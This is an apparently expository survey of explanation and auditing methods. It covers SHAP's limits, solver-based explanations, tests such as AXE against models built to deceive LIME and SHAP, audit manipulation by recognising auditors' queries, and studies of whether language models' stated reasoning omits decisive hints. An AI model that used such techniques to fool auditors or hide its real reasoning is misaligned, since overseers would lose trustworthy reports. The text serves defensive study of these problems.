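Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's top five features with those from nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and 0 for handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools' results, which overstates the disagreement on the smallest datasets. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A few pixel values may count as sufficient because no other image in the sample shares them, so the result for digits may reflect nuSHAP's limits as well as SHAP's.

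### What attributions cannot reveal

Users often want to know what a model would do if one feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably answer this question.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline's average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

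Two one-feature models show the problem. Suppose the feature's baseline is 0 and its actual value is 1. Model A's output equals the feature. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 when the feature is 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so a complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing the feature from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

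The theorem applies this idea to any two ways a model might behave near an input. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the other is present, each in the worst case. For any rule that uses only the feature's attribution,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

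The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary beyond the small range in question and the baseline includes values outside that range. The second is that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The theorem does not apply if, for example, the user knows that the model is linear. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every attribution is misleading.

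Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether the explanations could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they are weaker evidence about methods that highlight whole regions.

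SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem shows what SHAP cannot do as a result. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking is one that ranks every pair of features. The proof was checked in the programming language Lean. If one model relies more on income and an equally good model relies more on savings, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the pair unranked.

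### Which uses of SHAP survive

SHAP is still a valid way to divide the difference between an output and an average among the features, as in the Wells Fargo method, provided the user states which average and how the software fills in missing features. In a linear model, if the software fills them in independently, dividing a feature's Shapley value by the difference between its actual and average values gives its coefficient. In a more complex model, a large Shapley value can suggest a shortcut, but the auditor then has to test for it directly.

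The results show that readers can't infer from a positive value that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a value of zero that the model ignores the feature. Both inferences are common, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the measured benefit, though the values alone could not justify that conclusion.

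Direct testing can answer the question if the output cannot change too steeply. Let $L$ be the steepest possible rate of change, $\delta$ the range over which the feature varies, and $\varepsilon$ the smallest change in output that matters. With $n$ random trials, Bilodeau and colleagues' test never reports an effect that isn't there, and detects a real one with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

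For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials give a 92% chance of detection. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 trials for a similar result, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features.

### How large a model solvers can handle

Finding a minimal sufficient set requires a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, set out the usual search:

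1. Start with all the features in the set.
2. Remove one and ask the solver whether the rest still guarantee the output.
3. If they don't, put the feature back.
4. Repeat for every other feature.

In the lending example, trying the features in the order income, no default, guarantor gives {income, guarantor}. Trying the guarantor before no default gives the other set. A solver therefore returns one valid explanation, and there may be others.

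For a neural network, each of these questions is NP-complete, so no known method answers all such questions quickly. Explaining an image with thousands of pixels requires answering thousands of them. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that one type of solver took hours to produce explanations, even though some networks in the study had only 16 hidden neurons.

Calculating bounds on a network's scores is faster than finding exact answers. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, a small network has three inputs and two classes, and two inputs are fixed while the third varies from 0 to 1. The first class's score then stays between 15 and 22, and the second's between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs guarantee that the network predicts the second class. Overlapping ranges would have left the question open, because calculated bounds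 can be wider than the true range.

One method merges neurons that behave alike and first searches the smaller network for a sufficient set of input features. Any set that is sufficient there is also sufficient for the original network. If the set is larger than necessary, the method restores some neurons and searches again.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds to discard many features at once. The features have to be checked together, because it can be safe to discard either of two features but not both, as with no default and the guarantor. In March 2026, the paper reported the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a case that exact methods could not handle. The resulting feature sets are proven sufficient, but may contain features that an exact solver would remove.

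The guarantees for the ResNet also hold only for limited changes to each pixel. If the permitted changes are small enough, no combination of them can alter the output, so even an empty set of pixels is a sufficient explanation. The size of an explanation therefore depends partly on the range of changes the tester allows, and a small explanation doesn't necessarily mean that the model used few features.

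*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by replacing pixels with concepts. The researchers erase concepts from a model's internal representation and look for the smallest remaining set that preserves the prediction. For some pictures of ships, the concept "harbour" was enough, which suggests that the model was relying on the background. Their quick check assumes that restoring a concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it, so the results are less certain than a solver's.

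### Approximate guarantees and stability certificates

For larger models, a tester can use random samples instead of a solver. The tester keeps the selected features, fills in the others at random and counts how often the output changes. If the output changes with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of no changes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. After 1,000 trials without a change, the tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 0.3%.

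This works for any model the tester can run, and the number of trials doesn't depend on the model's size. But the guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the random values, and it allows rare exceptions. Bassan and colleagues used a solver to check sets from methods without proofs and found that the sets were usually not sufficient.

A stability certificate guarantees that a model's output stays the same when up to a set number of the features left out of a rationale are restored. For example, if ten patches of a photograph produce the answer "cat", a certificate for five patches means that revealing any five or fewer of the others would not change the answer. This rules out a rationale that works only because a few patches with contrary evidence are hidden. It doesn't prove faithfulness, since any rationale would qualify for a certificate if the model always answered "cat".

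### Proving that a company ran the promised method

A customer usually can't inspect a lender's model, so she can't tell whether the lender calculated her explanation correctly and from that model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties the lender to one set of model weights without disclosing them. The customer then sends her details and a random number. The lender combines her number with one it has already committed to and uses the result to generate LIME's altered copies, so neither side can choose them. It returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. Her computer can check the proof without access to the weights.

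For standard LIME with 300 altered copies, producing a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes and checking it took up to 0.12 seconds. For a variant that first finds the nearest input with a different outcome, producing a proof took 4.85 minutes and checking it took 0.30 seconds. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units and at most 23 input features, so these times don't show that the method is practical for large models.

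The proof shows that the lender ran LIME as promised, but not that LIME describes the model faithfully. A model trained to give harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions would also pass this check. Yadav and colleagues note that ruling this out would require proving how the lender trained the model.

### Models designed for checkable attributions

Another approach is to train the model so that its attributions support clear predictions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They define a faithful attribution by two conditions:

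- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts how the output will change after an intervention, such as hiding a word, to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the intervention is of a kind that the model encountered or prepared for in training.

If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in an output's score and $\hat\Delta\ell$ the predicted change, agreement requires

$$|\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell|\le\xi$$

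where $\xi$ is the tolerance. Validity deals with the out-of-distribution problem in perturbation tests. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden words, so an input with a word missing is familiar to it.

The model also has a layer just before the output that represents concepts, such as sports or a formal tone. The score for each possible word is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Because this last step is addition, one can calculate from the contributions exactly how changing a concept in that layer will change the score. The earlier layers, which determine how active each concept is, remain as hard to understand as in other models.

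A concept's contribution to a prediction can be exact even when the concept's label is misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. The contribution would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but readers could not tell from the label that information about gender had changed too. Madsen and colleagues therefore separately require that labels be accurate and that the concepts account for a stated share of the prediction.

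Agreement also depends on which interventions the tester tries. Steerling-8B's input attributions measure the effect of hiding one word at a time, so two interchangeable words, like "good" and "great" in the film review, could each get a score of 0. Adding those scores would give the wrong prediction that hiding both changes nothing.

The design reduces performance relatively little. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept layer makes up 4% of its parameters. In smaller experiments, the performance loss did not grow as the researchers increased training computation. But an organisation has to adopt this design before training, so it doesn't help an auditor explain a model that was trained without it.

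## Checking explanations supplied by an interested party

An auditor often receives explanations from the company whose model she is checking, and the company gains if the model looks fair. A model can discriminate even when LIME or SHAP attributes its outputs to harmless features.

Some researchers have tried to strengthen the tools. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) gives LIME and SHAP more realistic altered inputs. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) adds anomaly detection, which gives the auditor a corrected explanation and a measure of how suspicious the model's behavior is. A more recent approach tests the explanation the tools produced, without changing the tools.

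### How AXE scores an explanation

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, call their test AXE. It assumes that the features an explanation ranks highest should be enough to predict what the model does. The steps are:

1. For one real case, take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the $k$ real cases that are most similar on those features alone.
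3. Use the model's outputs for those neighbours to predict its output for the original case.
4. Repeat for every case. The score is the share of outputs predicted correctly.

The auditor should leave the original case out of step 2, because the model's output for that case would reveal the answer. She also needs the model's outputs, not the recorded outcomes.

Suppose a model uses only the first of two features and outputs 1 when that feature is positive. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For a case at (2, 2), neighbours chosen by the first feature all have an output of 1, so an explanation naming that feature scores about 1. Neighbours chosen by the second feature are split evenly between the two outputs, so an explanation naming it scores about 0.5.

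AXE follows three principles:

- Local contextualisation: the test must be able to prefer different explanations for different cases.
- Model relativism: it must be able to prefer different explanations for different models.
- On-manifold evaluation: only the model's behaviour on realistic inputs should affect the score.

Several older measures violate the second principle. For example, comparing an explanation's ranking with the coefficients of a linear model gives the same result whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. Perturbation tests violate the third principle because they depend on artificial inputs.

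### Results on deceptive models

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that based their decisions on a protected attribute while misleading either LIME or SHAP. The models used three public datasets: German Credit (loans), COMPAS (defendants' risk of reoffending), and Communities and Crime (crime rates in American communities). The protected attribute was sex in German Credit and race in the other two.

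The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand. Each named one feature, either the protected attribute or a decoy that the model ignored. They compared AXE with two perturbation measures: the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which should be high, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU), which should be low.

The table covers the six models with a single decoy. Each cell gives the correct explanation's score, then the decoy's. An asterisk means that the decoy scored better.

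| Dataset | Tool misled | AXE | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | LIME | 1.000, 0.680 | 0.032, 0.148* | 0.486, 0.536 |
| German Credit | SHAP | 0.990, 0.690 | 0.037, 0 | 0.475, 0.529 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.992, 0.739 | 0.006, 0 | 0.481, 0.479* |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.968, 0.761 | 0.006, 0.035* | 0.091, 0.077* |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 1.000, 0.765 | 0.103, 0 | 0.479, 0.460* |
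| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.985, 0.765 | 0.089, 0.006 | 0.446, 0.429* |

AXE scored the correct explanation highest for all ten models, while PGI failed for three and PGU for seven. Some of PGI's successes are also doubtful. For the COMPAS model that misled LIME, PGI gave the correct explanation 0.006 and the decoy 0, but explanations naming other features the model ignores averaged 0.067.

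*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents the same results as a "100% success rate", but the test was favourable. On realistic inputs, the models used only the protected attribute, so that attribute alone was almost certain to predict their outputs. A real lender's model would probably combine it with income, debts and other features. If income alone predicted 95% of the outputs, an explanation naming income would score 0.95, and the other 5% could still be discriminatory refusals.

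### When an ignored feature scores well

AXE uses only the data and the model's outputs, so a feature the model ignores can score well if it is correlated with one the model uses. The experiments did not vary this correlation, but the loan records from the first section can illustrate its effect. Suppose the lender's model approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B, while its explanations name the applicant's district.

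For simplicity, this example treats all applicants with the same value of a feature as neighbours. In District X, 150 of the 230 applicants belong to group B, so AXE predicts refusal and is right 150 times. Elsewhere, 720 of the 770 applicants belong to group A, so it predicts approval and is right 720 times. The false explanation scores 870/1,000, or 0.87. An explanation naming group would score 1, and one naming a feature unrelated to group would score about 0.80, because the model approves 80% of applicants.

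A score of 0.87 would look good if the auditor had nothing to compare it with. She should therefore calculate AXE for each feature, including the protected attribute, and the score she would get by always guessing the most common output. In the experiments, features that the models did not use scored between 0.53 and 0.79.

Comparison doesn't always help, because a feature the model ignores can outscore every feature it uses. Suppose a model approves applicants who pass at least two of three independent checks, and half of all applicants pass each one. Any single check predicts the output 75% of the time. An outside credit rating that isn't an input to the model might agree with the output 90% of the time, so with $n=1$ the rating would score higher than any check. The three checks scored together would get 1, so the auditor should try several values of $n$.

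*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) warns that explanation methods can also encode a prediction in their choice of features. If ten irrelevant features each independently predict a given output correctly 60% of the time, at least one will almost always be right. An explanation that named that feature in each case would score almost perfectly. Using the same features for every case would remove this advantage.

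Rawal and colleagues' 2026 paper applies AXE to Rashomon sets, groups of models that make similar predictions but may reach them differently. AXE can distinguish these models only where their outputs differ, so if two models give identical outputs for every case in the data, any explanation gets the same score for both.

When AXE is inconclusive, the auditor can compare real applicants who share one feature but differ in the other. In District X, the model approved all 80 applicants from group A and refused all 150 from group B, so district can't explain the difference. But if everyone in group B lived in District X and nobody else did, the auditor could not use the records to separate the effects of the two features. Popoola and Sheppard claim more generally that explanations produced from outside a model cannot certify that its reasoning is fair, because observed data don't identify causes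 without further assumptions.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

Another approach combines two tools with different weaknesses. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 against the weaker deceptive models and declined gradually against stronger ones. LIME alone failed more abruptly, and SHAP alone began to fail against weaker models.

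Multiplying the scores is a risky way to combine them. If either tool gives the protected attribute a score of zero, the product is zero, so misleading one tool can be enough to hide the attribute's influence. The researchers also describe SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, as with the −0.15 for district in the earlier lending example. Multiplying two negative scores gives a positive one, which reverses the meaning.

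Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SHLIME, which combines LIME and SHAP, against a model designed to mislead it. They also did not check how well SHLIME explains ordinary models. An auditor could treat disagreement between LIME and SHAP as a reason to investigate, but agreement between them is weak evidence of fairness.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

A company can also mislead an auditor with true explanations, for example by disclosing a harmless counterfactual and withholding the others. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender who tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The lender doesn't tell her that being male would have been enough on its own, although his stated policy is to prefer explanations with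 fewer changes.

Their definition depends on a procedure fixed in advance: the models, the search methods, the criterion for ranking counterfactuals and a rule for breaking ties. Let $\mathcal{E}(x)$ be all the counterfactuals that this procedure can produce for applicant $x$. An explanation $e$ is cherry-picked if

$$\exists\,e'\in\mathcal{E}(x):\ \text{rank}_x(e')<\text{rank}_x(e)$$

where rank 1 is the best. In other words, the company had a better explanation by its own criterion and gave another. The definition ignores motive, so an honest mistake would count as well.

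The company may also choose the criterion after seeing the results. In another example, a woman of 30 earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One counterfactual changes her income to €28,000 and her gender to male. Another changes her income to €26,000, her job to a permanent one and her age to 31. The first is better by number of changes, but the second is slightly better by distance after rescaling the features (1.025 against 1.044). A lender that wanted to hide the role of gender could present the second and claim that distance had been its criterion from the start.

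How much the auditor can detect depends on her access to the procedure:

- **Full access:** The auditor has the stated models, code, seeds and criterion, so she can rerun the search. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that avoided counterfactuals changing sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated criterion was distance, the rerun exposed some of its choices. When it was the number of changes, the first 10 cases showed no discrepancy, but the first 100 showed 8.
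- **Partial access:** Some components are missing, such as the seeds. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted search found explanations with fewer changes on average, so the quality of the explanations did not reliably reveal the ban.
- **Explanations only:** Detection is infeasible in practice, with rare exceptions. Suppose a lender claims to use a scorecard that adds points for each feature, but its explanations tell women to earn more than €50,000 and men to earn less. No such scorecard could produce both.

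If 8% of cases would reveal a discrepancy, a random sample of 10 would miss every such case about 43% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 2%. Even a rerun that reproduces every explanation shows only that the stated procedure could have produced them, because the company may have tried other procedures without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the criterion, seeds and search budget in advance, preferably through industry-specific standards.

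### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Whether they contradict each other or the type of model the company claims to use | Whether they are faithful, and what the company withheld |
| Queries to the model | How outputs change when she changes an input, and the gap between groups on her test cases | Whether customers get the same answers |
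| Data on real cases, with outputs | The gap in recorded decisions, and AXE scores | Which of two closely correlated features the model uses, and whether the records are complete |
| Data on real cases, without outputs | An estimate from a replica, if she knows the model's type and settings | Whether the replica behaves like the original |
| The model itself | Results of her own explanation tools and perturbation tests, and whether reported outputs match its internal activity | Whether the company uses this model for its decisions, and which explanations it considered |

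A company can easily manipulate an audit that relies on query access if it recognises the auditor's queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. According to the report, Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, without systematically checking its other advertisements.

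A company can hide a prohibited gap between groups by falsifying very few answers. To reduce an observed gap of $|d|$ to the permitted $\varepsilon$, it must change at least $(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$ answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of test cases from the smaller group. With 400 cases split evenly between two groups, hiding a gap that is 1 percentage point over the limit takes only two changed answers.

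The auditor can include check queries whose true answers she already knows, perhaps from the company's public service. If the company changes $m$ of $n$ answers, $k$ check queries detect it with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where $q$ is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check query. With 20 unrecognisable checks among 400 queries, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching two changes. Hiding an excess of 20 points would take 40 changes, which she would catch about 88% of the time. Godinot and colleagues increase the number of changes needed by making the company answer a much larger set of queries, from which the auditor secretly retrieves only the answers she wants. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) compares the answers with those of models the auditor would expect for the task, which works only if her expectations are close to the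 truth.

More detailed outputs make manipulation easier to detect. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors to recognise when a company had returned a model's answer to a different input. Given only yes-or-no outputs, the detectors scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's raw scores raised the result by 0.08 on average. Access to its internal layers added another 0.11, almost all of it from the layers closest to the output and the input.

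The number of queries mattered more than the depth of access for measuring the gap between groups. With enough computing power, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues used small models with five input features for both tasks, so the figures may not apply to larger models. Detailed outputs can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In one test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the audit needed an average of 2,349 queries with decisions alone and 708 with raw scores, although an audit of raw scores only approximates an audit of decisions.

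Sometimes auditors have data but can't query the model. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a Dutch investigation of an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The investigators had only tables of correct and incorrect decisions by group, but these served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net had neither outputs nor query access, so it built a replica of a benefit fraud model and tested it on invented profiles.

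Records with missing features can mislead an auditor who has to run them through the model herself. In simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues, removing unimportant features made little difference, but removing a single important one could lead to the wrong conclusion. Small samples and missing demographic data cause further errors.

An auditor who has access to the model no longer depends on the company's explanations, but she still needs evidence that the company uses the same model to make decisions about customers. The cryptographic proofs described earlier can provide this evidence for individual decisions.

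## Checking a language model's account of its own reasons

A lender that uses a language model can ask it why it refused an applicant and get a fluent answer. Like any other explanation, that answer can be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, cited the same debt ratio for opposite decisions. Researchers have also begun to translate a model's internal activity into words, which may offer a way around this problem, but the translations need testing too.

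### Changing the factor the model names

In a counterfactual test, the model names the factor that decided its answer, the tester changes that factor, and the answer should change as the explanation implies. For example, a tester might check a hypothetical lender's model like this:

1. Run the model 30 times on the same application, because its answers can vary. It refuses 27 times and gives the applicant's debt-to-income ratio of 45% as the deciding reason.
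2. Lower the ratio to 20% and leave everything else alone. If the explanation is right, refusals should become rare, but the model still refuses 25 times.
3. Restore the ratio and change something the explanation left out, such as the applicant's district. The model now refuses only 4 times.

The explanation named a factor that made little difference and omitted one that made a large difference. Step 2 alone would not have been enough. If a low income were also sufficient for refusal, lowering her debts would not change the decision even though they counted against her. A tester who suspects this should change both factors together.

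Testers can also alter a model's written reasoning, the steps it sets out before its answer, to see whether the answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, which suggests that it did not depend on the written steps. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a model might notice an inserted error and ignore it.

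A more common test plants a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If removing the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentioned the hint, the reasoning left out something decisive. Success with hints may not carry over to other questions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points to a training method from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026). The method brought a gain of 35 percentage points in tests with hints, but only 2 points on general benchmark questions.

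### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues therefore built a system called CHIVE, which looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and finds out what causes it. Most of its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It works in four stages:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags behaviour that seems odd.
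3. The second model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Its description gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. To test whether the names "max" and "min" had caused the error, the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic. The error then appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30.

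The researchers rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the written explanations probably miss part of the cause. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by at most 15. They leave out the cases in between.

Two models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, had to predict their own behaviour. In one test, a user asked for a verdict on a Reddit post about a personal dispute and added an opinion. In another, the prompt for an exam question hinted at an answer. After answering, the model had to judge whether it would have answered differently without the opinion or hint. Each test had 150 cases where the answer would have changed and 150 where it would not.

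The table shows how often each predictor correctly and incorrectly answered "yes". The trained versions had learned from roughly 40,000 CHIVE results about their own behaviour, none from hint tests. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations and answered the same questions.

| Model studied | Predictor | Opinions: correct "yes" | Opinions: wrong "yes" | Exam hints: correct "yes" | Exam hints: wrong "yes" |
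|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Without training, the small model almost always answered "yes" and the large one almost always answered "no", so their accounts of what had influenced them were nearly useless. Training helped both, but the large model still missed most of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its verdict.

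Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The large model became better at recognising when a hint had driven its answer (its accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68), but the small one did not improve. On new CHIVE cases, the explanations helped weaker language models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because their confident, specific predictions were often wrong.

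### Asking a model to reverse its own decision

A model can also explain its classification by writing a counterfactual. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had each model classify a text, then edit it as little as possible to change the model's own classification. They gave the edited text back to the same model and measured the flip rate, the share of cases where the classification changed.

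The study covered ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, using the film reviews and sentence pairs from *ERASER*. Larger models did much better. The correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Going from 1 to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which is enough to go from explanations that usually fail to ones that usually work.

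The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Asking models to identify the key evidence before editing made the edits smaller and increased their overlap with the passages that human annotators had marked, but it lowered the flip rate. The explanations became more plausible but less faithful, so a tester who judged them by their agreement with people would have chosen the worse method.

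A high flip rate is limited evidence. If a model turns "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" into "a dull, witless, tedious movie" and then calls it negative, the flip doesn't show which of the three original adjectives mattered. The edited texts generally stayed close to the originals, which rules out wholesale rewriting, but the researchers don't claim that the edits were the smallest possible.

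*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that self-explanations help predict what a model will do. This may be compatible with the poor results from CHIVE, which selects behaviour that looks odd. A model could give useful explanations of its routine decisions and still be unable to explain its strangest ones.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

One objection to all these tests is that they compare a model's words only with its other outputs. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant's debts as the reason for refusing her, and approves her once they are lower. This consistency doesn't show that the explanation came from any knowledge of how the model reached the first decision. The model may have learned that lenders refuse people with heavy debts, and used this both to decide and to explain.

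An experiment by Karvonen and colleagues supports part of the objection. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. A model that could consult its own internal state should have predicted itself better than the other model did, but in both cases the other model did equally well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but only in hint tests. It is unclear whether the effect is fragile or needs more training data to appear on varied tasks.

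Many users need to know whether a model's explanation matches its behaviour. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats faithful self-description as a form of self-consistency, in which a model's description of its behaviour must match what it does. Karvonen and colleagues likewise define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, rather than an account of internal computation. A refused applicant, for example, wants to know what would change the decision. A tester can find out by running the model again with the application changed, regardless of where the explanation came from.

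The reply succeeds for claims of this kind, but it doesn't cover claims about what happened inside the model, such as whether it considered an applicant's religion but then wrote about her debts. Those claims require evidence from the model's internal activity.

### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so people can't interpret it alone. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts by rewriting each activation $x$ as a sum of a few components:

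$$x\approx\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and $z_j$ is how strongly that direction is present. For any given activation, nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. Researchers call these directions features, though they are patterns inside the model and not parts of its input. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt activation and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features at once.

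This formula doesn't require the features to mean anything to people. Another language model usually names them afterwards by reading the texts on which each feature is most active and describing what those texts have in common. So the features may not correspond to anything the model being studied uses, and their names may be inaccurate.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested the features on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, some far more often than others. Four leading types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong components.

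Real language models don't come with a list of correct features, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones, much as a randomisation check compares trained and random networks. They made three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random, and training can't change them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature are random, and training can adjust only the threshold and the directions.
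- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting positions.

On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, the ordinary autoencoders often didn't win easily, as they should have if the usual scores measured real discoveries. One score measures how well another language model can predict, from a feature's name, which texts will activate it. Ordinary features averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88. In a test of whether a single feature could identify a concept such as a text's language or sentiment, the ordinary and frozen-decoder versions both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of features available, some will match a concept by chance.

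The other results are less damaging than the researchers suggest when they write that the baselines "match" ordinary autoencoders. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so the soft-frozen version could still learn a good deal. The fully frozen versions reproduced only 58% and 60% of the variation in activations, against 85% for an ordinary autoencoder. They also did worse at targeted edits, scoring about 0.6 compared with 0.72 to 0.74. One such edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

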